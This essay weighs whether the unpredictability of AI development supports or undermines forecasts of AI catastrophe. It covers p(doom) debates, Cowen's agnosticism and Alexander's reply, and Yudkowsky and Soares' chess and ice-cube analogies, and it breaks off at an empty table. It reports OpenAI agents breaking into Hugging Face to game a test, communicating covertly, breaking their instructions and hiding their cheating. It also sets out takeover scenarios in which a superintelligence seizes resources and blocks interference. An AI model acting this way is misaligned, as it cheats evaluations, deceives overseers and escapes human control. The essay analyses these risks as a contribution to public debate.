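# Whether the unpredictability of AI development supports or undermines forecasts of catastrophe

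## What is being forecast, and what about AI is unpredictable?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of the chance that AI will kill a large share of humanity or permanently remove human control over the future. Nobody can check them against past cases, because nothing comparable has happened. AI progress also often surprises even the people who produce it. Some argue that the future of AI is therefore too hard to predict for anyone to expect a disaster with confidence. Others argue that a powerful technology is dangerous if its own makers cannot predict it.

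In autumn 2026, the BBC journalist Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for foundational work on AI, whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within ten years, above 10%. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies chips for training AI, said of Hinton's number, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). He also called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). Hinton answered that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.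 He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *'We're creating alien beings'*, 2026).

Huang and Hinton both appeal to our ignorance of how AI will develop. Huang uses it to argue against the 10% estimate, yet he has put the chance of extinction by 2030 at virtually nothing, which is also a forecast. Hinton uses it to argue against Huang, but still finds 10% reasonable. The two estimates are compatible, since a person could think extinction almost impossible by 2030 and 10% likely by 2036.

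Derbyshire's question arose from an argument that had begun a few days earlier. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years working on the early training of models at two leading AI companies, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. He posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both posts. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that public attention to AI risk surged, then grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Both men were warning about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now",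 according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

### What the number refers to

Researchers call a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). The term usually refers to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but people use different thresholds. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if the disaster would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and civilisation could recover, and existential if civilisation could never recover. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a forecasting project that covers losses ranging from a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone. The same person could give very different probabilities for these events without being inconsistent.

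In the scenario behind most high estimates, companies first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Since AI research is intellectual work, these systems can help design their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and may be gradual or sudden. It ends in superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The outcome then depends on alignment, meaning whether developers have made the system pursue the aims they intended. If they have not, the worry is that it will pursue aims of its own and people will no longer be able to outwit it or switch it off.

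It helps to split a dated forecast in two. Suppose, for simplicity, that only superintelligence (S) could cause the catastrophe. Then for any deadline T:

$$P(\text{doom by } T) = P(S \text{ by } T) \times P(\text{doom by } T \mid S \text{ by } T)$$

Two people can have the same p(doom) but disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 95% chance of causing extinction if it does. The other puts those chances at 95% and 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 9.5%. If they learned that superintelligence was coming next year, the first person's p(doom) would rise to about 95%, and the second's to about 10%.

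Some of the best-known forecasts give only the second factor. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. This forecast is conditional, so it can be true even if no one ever builds superintelligence.

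Many commentators reject the percentages altogether. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says AI companies' employees are guessing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly complains that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford objects that this method is of little use for predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be alive to check a correct one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* proposes examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers instead. These are fair objections to treating a p(doom), which is a rough degree of belief, as a measured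 accident rate. But they do not show that the risk is small, and the Big Technology column itself warns against dismissing the fears completely.

### Five things that may be unpredictable

"AI is unpredictable" can mean at least five things, and people on both sides slide from one to another.

The most familiar kind of unpredictability is about when a capability will arrive. One example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, forecasters gave AI only a small chance of solving it soon, but AI then solved it.

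Forecasts can also concern *the route*, meaning the technical methods that produce the progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives an example. Developers used to improve their models mostly through bigger training runs on more data. Increasingly, the gains come after that initial training, from refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as its size implied. GPT-5 then beat it on a range of tests, probably with less computing power for training. Someone who had forecast better models through ever bigger training runs would have been right about the improvement but only partly right about the cause, since bigger runs do still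 help.

Forecasting *what the next model can do* is a separate problem. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are observed regularities that link computing power to performance. Training with ten times the computing power improves performance by a roughly predictable amount. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held while models grew a millionfold. But it applies to technical measures of performance, and developers cannot use it to predict which particular skills a model will have. For instance, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, where one might have expected slow improvement with size. Researchers call such jumps emergent capabilities and disagree about how unpredictable they are. In the case of addition, at least part of the surprise came from how people prompted the models.

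Even a developer who knew exactly what a model could do might not know *how it would behave*. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They were trying to do well on a test. The Breakthrough Journal essay reports that they used message boards to communicate covertly, violated their instructions and covered up their cheating, but argues that there is little evidence they acted of their own volition. Whether or not they did, an engineer who knew that these agents could find security holes would not have known from that alone that they would exploit them to cheat on a test.

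Finally, it is hard to foresee *how society will respond*, as Coxon's resignation shows. William Saunders had told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Neither changed the public debate much. Coxon was little known, yet people viewed his post more than 170 million times. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives no firm explanation for the difference. The Noahpinion essay offers the Navier–Stokes result, the Hugging Face attack or simply the visible improvement of AI as possible reasons, while Harford wonders about the manic cheerfulness of Hubinger's exclamation mark. Since commentators cannot agree on what caused the reaction, probably nobody could have predicted when it would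 happen.

Someone can know little about one of these things and a lot about another. Bensinger and colleagues are very unsure when superintelligence will arrive. They would not rule out a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. They are far more confident about what would follow, which is a coherent position whether or not that confidence is justified. Similarly, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, just as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and this prediction doesn't require knowing how OpenAI will get there. Conversely, OpenAI chose how to train the agents that attacked Hugging Face and when to test them, but knowing the method and the date would not have revealed what the agents were going to do.

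Forecasts of AI's timing and of its danger can change fairly independently, as Hinton's have. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he once expected 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and a risk of more than 50%, with no deadline, in April 2024. By September 2026 his estimate was 10% again, but within a decade.

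A sceptic who appeals to unpredictability therefore has to say what is unpredictable and why the forecast depends on it. A missed date for a mathematical proof is good evidence against confident dates, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers want. None of this shows that anyone knows the outcome, and those who predict disaster must also show that their conclusion holds despite whatever they admit they cannot foresee.

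### How wide the range is to 2030

Respectable opinions differ very widely even on AI capabilities alone. Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD to develop four paths that capabilities could take to 2030, and they regard all four as plausible.

- Progress stalls. AI quickly does many tasks that take a person hours, but it stays unreliable and needs a lot of human support. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
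- Progress slows. People get useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct their own errors but lack a robust ability to learn new skills. Antibiotic discovery went this way after its early breakthroughs.
- Progress continues. AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, under high-level direction. The parallel is the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
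- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad strategic goals that it can revise, partly because AI has helped to develop better AI. DNA sequencing improved at this sort of accelerating pace between 2000 and 2020.

They find little expert consensus on which path is most likely, and say that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. The inputs are somewhat easier to project. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and energy and chip supplies could probably support that until around 2030, if investors keep paying. But estimates of how much more efficient training methods become each year range from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, that would compound to a gain of anywhere from eightfold to more than two hundredfold.

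The largest unknown is how much AI will speed up AI research. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a stall in which progress halts after 2025 and capabilities stay largely unchanged. That scenario now looks wrong, because AI has since solved Navier–Stokes. Progress could still plateau at some higher level. That would matter a great deal to Hubinger's forecast, which has a deadline, but hardly at all to Bensinger and colleagues' claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence.

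### Who holds what

Four positions recur in the argument. Besides the people already introduced, they involve Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of such a large change. Cowen has also asked why people who expect doom don't bet against the stock market, a challenge Shapira takes up in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The most developed alternative to all four positions comes from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species.

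| Position | Held by | What they expect | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain catastrophe | Yudkowsky, Soares | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | The date |
| Substantial risk | Hubinger, Hinton, Christiano | A serious chance of catastrophe; for Hubinger, more than 10% for extinction within a decade | Whether it happens at all |
| Radical agnosticism | Cowen | No particular outcome | Nearly everything about the long-run effects |
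| Gradual, manageable change | Narayanan, Kapoor | Large effects on the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies | The details of how society adapts |

The positions cannot be ranked on a single scale from pessimism to optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares are the most certain of disaster, but their certainty is conditional. They and their co-authors also hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert disaster. Someone who thought such a response likely could agree with their whole view of superintelligence and still report a lower p(doom) than Hubinger.

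## If nobody can foresee AI's effects, should we expect no catastrophe?

Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can know enough about the long run to make a case for doom. He does not dispute any particular step in such a case. He published his essay on the subject, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, in March 2023 on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. Scott Alexander soon replied that Cowen had mistaken ignorance for safety.

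### From the printing press to agnosticism

Cowen argues from history that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what printing would do. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People at the start of the fossil-fuel era were no better able to foresee its effects. Cowen thinks people can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that nobody, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and OpenAI head Sam Altman, is good at forecasting the medium or long term.

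He concludes that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including extinction by AI. He calls this position radical agnosticism, and he thinks it is a mistake to argue with pessimists on their own terms. In his view, extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other specific future, and showing that extinction is possible therefore achieves little.

Cowen argues that intelligent people come to expect doom because long argument creates an illusion of predictability, and that this illusion favours pessimism. It is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe a destroyed world than to explain how a transformed society would work. On his account, people who reason about the future from a blank slate will grow more pessimistic the longer they continue, whether or not the danger is real.

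Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. His case for going ahead with AI also depends on the claim that standing still is not an option. As recently as March 2026, he warned that America's enemies would not slow down even if America did. He also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. That expectation is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism, because it is a forecast of what a radical technology will do.

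### What would make ignorance reassuring?

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander names the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Cowen never writes that it will be fine; Alexander adds that conclusion. But Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility that should not impress anyone very much. That sounds like a low probability, and Alexander can't find what supports it. He tests three possible justifications using an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Hardly anyone would be comforted by having no idea what was going to happen.

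One candidate is the rule that a danger has no chance of happening until someone proves otherwise. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid outbreak, doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. Absence of evidence is sometimes informative, as when we assume that an untested drug doesn't cure cancer, but only because most things don't cure cancer. Cowen's essay doesn't commit him to so crude a rule, and the other two candidates serve him better: that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes, or that things which kill humanity are extremely rare.

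### Counting the possible outcomes

The idea that extinction is unlikely because so much else could happen resembles an old rule of probability, the principle of indifference. If exactly one of *n* possibilities must come true, and there is no reason to favour any of them, the rule gives each a probability of 1/*n*. This works well for dice, because the symmetry of a die settles what to count. For the future of AI, the answer depends on how someone divides it up. With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 50%. With a hundred outcomes, only one of them catastrophic, it is 1%. If sixty of the hundred describe different catastrophes, it is 60%. In general,

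$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \frac{k}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of futures on the list and *k* is the number of catastrophic ones. Whoever writes the list chooses both.

Alexander applies this to the starship. The aliens might be scientists who want to study us, or missionaries, or settlers interested only in Venus, or they might have died long ago. With a hundred such possibilities, the chance that they kill everyone comes out at 1%, and someone who thought of more could get it below 0.5%. Alexander objects that the possibilities need not be equally specific or likely. He asks whether a religion that requires the aliens to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years should count as much as a wish to study us.

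The trouble isn't confined to silly lists. It also affects the twofold-to-sixfold range of estimates for yearly gains in training efficiency. Suppose someone knows nothing else, assumes that the rate will stay constant, and spreads their belief evenly across that range. They will give a 50% chance to a rate above fourfold. Over three years, however, the same range runs from 8-fold to 216-fold, and a fourfold yearly rate compounds to 64-fold. If they spread their belief evenly across the three-year gain instead, they get

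$$P(\text{gain} > 64) = \frac{216-64}{216-8} \approx 73\%$$

A yearly rate above fourfold and a three-year gain above 64-fold are the same event. Indifference gives it a 50% chance on the yearly scale and a 73% chance on the three-year scale, and someone who knew nothing else would have no reason to prefer either scale.

Cowen could reply that he isn't counting anything. He says only that each specific scenario is unlikely, which is true of any future described in enough detail, including the pleasant ones. But a catastrophe can happen in many ways, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

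$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k$$

Here each *p* is the probability of one complete catastrophic scenario, and no two scenarios can both come true. Three scenarios at 0.1% each add up to 0.3%, while three hundred add up to 30%. Someone could therefore accept that every specific scenario is unlikely and still have almost any p(doom). This seems to be the largest gap in Cowen's argument, and his historical examples don't address it.

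Alexander's own argument has the division problem too. He holds that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as the nonsense claim that bloxors are greeblic, should give it a probability of 50%. This is defensible for pure nonsense, since "greeblic" might as easily mean the opposite. But if someone learned that greeblic was one of ten colours, and knew nothing else about bloxors, 10% would look more sensible. The words in "AI will cause human extinction" do have meanings, and extinction is a more specific outcome than "no extinction", which covers everything from a golden age to a permanent dictatorship. Alexander found the same fault of unequal specificity in the list of a hundred.

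Adding dates makes the problem worse. Someone who applied the rule would give a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 and also a 50% chance by 2050. Together these answers imply no chance of extinction in the twenty years between, and someone who claims to know nothing cannot justify that certainty.

Alexander's own estimate was 33% at the time, and he did not get it from the rule. He uses the rule to press Cowen, arguing that anyone who gives a number other than 50% must be relying on some information and should say what it is. That demand is reasonable even without the rule. A "distant possibility" might mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and Cowen doesn't say which. But the demand also applies to Alexander's 33%, and in this reply he says only that he has thought about the question a lot.

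### Choosing the precedents

Past cases are usually a better guide than imagined ones. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. If hardly anything has ever come close to killing humanity, perhaps forecasters should start with a very low probability of AI catastrophe and raise it only on strong evidence.

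Alexander answers that humanity has never met an alien starship or built an AI more intelligent than people, so neither has an obvious base rate, and any estimate depends on which past events are used for comparison. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a base rate near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which an intelligent species produced a more intelligent successor, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. Each time, he says, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a base rate near 100%. On LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of debating AI risk, people call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

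The two classes give very different probabilities of disaster under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples. After *s* disasters in *n* cases, the rule gives the next case a disaster probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). No disasters in a hundred inventions gives 1/102, or about 1%, while twelve in twelve successions gives 13/14, or about 93%. Even this correction uses the principle of indifference, since it starts by treating every underlying rate of disaster as equally likely.

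Neither class fits AI well. *Homo habilis* did not set out to create *Homo erectus*. Successor species descended from earlier ones and sometimes lived alongside them for a very long time. "Wiped out" is too strong for at least some of the dozen, because a population that slowly evolves into another has not been killed off by it. The record of inventions has a different weakness. Any living observer will find that no invention has killed everyone, because otherwise nobody would be left to check. Philosophers disagree about how much that should reduce the record's value as evidence. The inventions were also mostly tools with no aims of their own.

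Choosing between these classes requires deciding whether advanced AI is more like a printing press or a rival species in the ways that matter for human survival. That depends on whether it will pursue aims of its own and whether people could still switch it off. Pessimists argue about AI in these terms, and Cowen prefers not to. But neither he nor Alexander can use history to support their base rates, his low and Alexander's high, without addressing those questions.

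Cowen has since proposed another set of precedents. In a September 2026 column on the break-in at Hugging Face, which he excerpts on Marginal Revolution, he lists DDT, the Y2K computer bug, global warming, Covid, thalidomide and nuclear power. He regards them all as real problems that Americans overreacted to after vivid and frightening reports, and he thinks the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI will very likely fall well short of Covid or global warming. Yet Covid was Alexander's example of a danger that experts had dismissed too early. Both men could be right, since people can ignore a threat at first and overreact to it later. But Covid killed millions of people even if the public overreacted to it, so a record of overreaction is much weaker evidence about the size of the next danger than about how the public behaves.

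### Refusing to give a number

Cowen's position is stronger if he declines to name any probability, high or low. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for any odds. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Cowen doesn't use the term in his essay, but he appeals to the reader's "inner Hayekian". Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among so many people that no planner could collect it. If the effects of AI depend on how billions of people respond to it, a forecaster faces the same obstacle as Hayek's planner.

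Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known argument that this kind of uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. Let *p* be their probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Their choice when red wins implies that *p* is below ½. Their choice when black wins implies that 1 − *p* is below ½, so *p* must be above ½. No single value of *p* fits both choices. Some theorists think these people are making a mistake, while others think they are reasonably treating *p* as a range.

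An agnostic could treat AI in this way and say that the probability of catastrophe is between, for example, 0.1% and 60%. This would explain why Cowen won't exchange probability estimates with Yudkowsky, and it avoids having to divide the future into equal parts. But Cowen could no longer call catastrophe a distant possibility if his range reached 60%. Anyone who adopts this range has to reject both Jensen Huang's "virtually nothing" and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. What they should do with a range that wide depends on how they weigh the worst case.

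The range also needs reasons behind it. Why stop at 60%, or start at 0.1%? Someone might avoid the question by allowing everything between 0 and 100%, but then, under the standard method for updating such ranges, no ordinary evidence would ever narrow it. They would have made themselves unable to learn. (Someone who half trusts a worked-out argument for doom is better placed, because they at least have an estimate to adjust.)

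It is also unclear whether this agnosticism covers short-term forecasts. Cowen accepts that people can foresee the short-term effects of a new technology to some degree. Printing took centuries to have many of the effects he mentions, whereas Jacob Coxon warned of extinction by the end of this decade and Evan Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. The history of printing is therefore weak evidence against their forecasts, though they may be bad for other reasons.

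### Are disasters easier to imagine?

Cowen's psychological claim holds up better than his claim about probability. There is good evidence that detail makes a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

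People can tell a story of ruin about almost any technology. Noahpinion suggests that video games might absorb us so completely that we stop having children, and that universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away in comfort. Because such stories are easy to make up, coherence alone doesn't make one convincing.

In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because every one of them relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined three ways AI might help to end humanity: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome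 significant constraints. In this case, long study of possible disasters made extinction look harder to bring about. According to Talking Points Memo, the AI critic Gary Marcus thinks most of the industry insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields from which they imagine it will come. So the bias Cowen describes may come more from thinking about disaster in the abstract than from thinking about it for too long.

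Suppose reading and arguing have brought someone to a p(doom) of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, but the process made the case for disaster look three times stronger, in terms of odds, than it should have. Dividing the odds by three gives 1 to 2, or 33%. Getting from 60% down to 1% would take a distortion of about 150-fold. Cowen doesn't estimate the size of the distortion, and some people, including those whose companies profit from AI, have reasons to lean toward lower estimates. A modest discount for vivid stories of doom seems fair, but a bias of unknown size doesn't justify treating a serious risk as negligible.

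So Cowen has a good case for distrusting confident forecasts, including those of doom, and Alexander has a good case that ignorance alone should not reassure us. Neither has shown that ignorance implies a particular probability of catastrophe.

### Cowen's later demand for numbers

Before he published the essay, Cowen gave a more ordinary reason for doubting AI doom. In an interview from before the release of GPT-4, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said that a language model only predicts text, doesn't think, and doesn't interact with the physical world in a way that would let it destroy anything. New systems can make such claims about what AI can do out of date. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were built on language models and acted on other people's computers.

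After the essay, Cowen began asking the pessimists for more precision. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* transcribes part of a 2023 podcast in which he says he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and found that nobody had made one in about twenty years. Covid and climate change both had models that people could test against data. One reader responded by building a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at supervising it. By that reader's account, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought any model made at this stage would be what Hayek called a "pretense of knowledge", an objection that a radical agnostic like Cowen might have been expected to share.

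In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he made a more practical request in Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026). He asked worried people to estimate how much AI break-ins will add to the cost of cybersecurity, explain how anyone could check the estimate two or three years later, and list the shares they have bet against. This is at least consistent with his view that only the short term is predictable. But an accurate estimate of cybersecurity costs in 2028 would be little help in predicting what a superintelligence would do.

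In reply to the request for bets, the journalist Tom Chivers said he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that worried people could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if prices collapse. Many of the bad scenarios, he argues, include a period of panic in which the owner could cash in before the catastrophe. Few of the worried people buy these options, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to get that bad.

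Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares. They expect AI to transform the economy, and for an investor that matters more than the chance of extinction. A put option benefits its owner only if the market crashes while they are still alive to spend the money, so someone who expects a sudden catastrophe has no reason to buy one, however high their p(doom). Cowen does have a point against anyone who predicts a series of worsening disasters, since that person could profit from the early ones.

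The same limit applies to the share prices that Marginal Revolution cites. Large cybersecurity companies lost about 8–10% of their combined value in the days after the Hugging Face incident became public, and had recovered most of it by early September. Cowen suggests that the fall might have been larger if AI models were on the verge of doing truly terrible things. These price movements are reasonable evidence that investors did not expect ruinous cyberattacks soon, but those investors were not pricing in extinction, because nobody would survive to profit from betting on it.

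Cowen makes medium-term forecasts himself. According to the description of a talk he gave, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to raising economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, and AI will change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment. By the standard of his 2023 essay, that scenario is pretty unlikely because it is specific. His view now looks much closer to that of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect large but manageable change, than to agnosticism. His forecast depends on those bottlenecks holding, and people can examine whether they will without first settling whether the future is knowable.

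## Can the outcome be foreseen when the path cannot?

Cowen distrusts all long-run forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a few questions about the future are easy even when the questions around them are hopeless. It is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or to tell what a trend means. Researchers can often project a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, a year or two ahead. But *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's official site, explains that nobody knows what level of perplexity would let an AI kill everyone.

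They think everyone would die if someone built superintelligence soon, with anything like present techniques and understanding, and they consider this easy to predict. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the passage where they introduce the idea with the example of a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket has no idea which numbers will come up, but can be almost sure that the ticket will lose.

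### Melting ice and purple whales

Their next example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody could work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes, yet everyone knows the ice will melt. In a warm glass, the molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways as liquid water than as ice, and the collisions between them don't favour the rare arrangements.

A box of gas shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the box holds 100 molecules, and each is equally likely to be in the left or the right half. The chance of finding all of them on the left is

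$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx \frac{1}{10^{30}}$$

An ice cube contains roughly a trillion trillion molecules, so exceptions are even rarer. The outcome can be predicted without knowing the path, because the paths that end in water have nearly all the probability. The number of paths alone doesn't determine which outcome is likely. Even if a million paths ended badly and only one ended well, a good outcome would still be likely as long as that one path had most of the probability.

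In *Are you just pessimistic?*, also on the book's site, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One book could be filled with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't. They argue that this wouldn't mean the truth lies somewhere in the middle, because the outcome is too narrow to happen unless something powerful steers towards it. They think a superintelligence producing a good future for people is also too narrow an outcome to happen without such steering. Cowen, by contrast, treats extinction as one specific scenario among very many.

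Narrow outcomes are common, though, when someone is aiming for them. An airliner could be almost anywhere on Earth tomorrow, but it will probably be at the gate printed on the ticket because its crew will fly it there. AI companies are likewise trying to build systems that people can live with. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that the attempt will fail, and they argue that current training methods give people very little control over what an AI will aim for.

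### The stronger chess player

Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone who could predict all its moves would play as well as it does, so ordinary players can't predict them, but they can easily predict that they will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* to argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict but its success becomes easier to predict.

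Yudkowsky had made this argument in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. He only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes a state of mind in which people become less confident about what an intelligent agent will do and more confident about how things will turn out. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor had told Vinge that nobody could write his story about a human with amplified intelligence.

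It can be possible to predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In its example, a spectator estimates the probability of every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator gives each possible next move the same probability for both programs, but would expect to do much better playing against RandomBlue. A surprising move is probably good if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. Because the spectator can't calculate where the moves lead, a belief about Deep Blue's skill adds information that isn't in the move-by-move estimates. The effect disappears in very simple games such as noughts and crosses,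 where anyone can learn to play perfectly.

A reader of the 2008 essay objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path and reliably ends up in the hole, though nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another reader answered that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will go, whereas predicting Kasparov's victory also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

Ice predictably melts because nothing steers its molecules, just as nothing steers the pinball, while Stockfish predictably wins because it steers the game very well. Yudkowsky and Soares use both kinds of prediction. They think training will leave an AI with goals that nobody chose and that almost certainly have no place for people, and they expect the AI to pursue those goals as effectively as Stockfish pursues checkmate.

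Stockfish's goal is known, but they insist that nobody can predict the goals of a superintelligence. They rely instead on instrumental convergence to predict its behavior. This is the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and preventing anyone from interfering. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry power without knowing what the machine is for. Similarly, a forecaster might expect a superintelligence to take control of the world's resources without knowing what it would use them for.

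### What the argument needs

The forecast of catastrophe depends on having a justified way to assign probabilities to the goals an AI might end up with, and on nearly all the probability falling on goals that are fatal to people. It also depends on training not steering the AI towards goals that people could survive, and on the AI being able to overpower humanity. The prediction in each analogy has support that the forecast about AI lacks.

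| Analogy | Why the end is predictable | What supports the prediction | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
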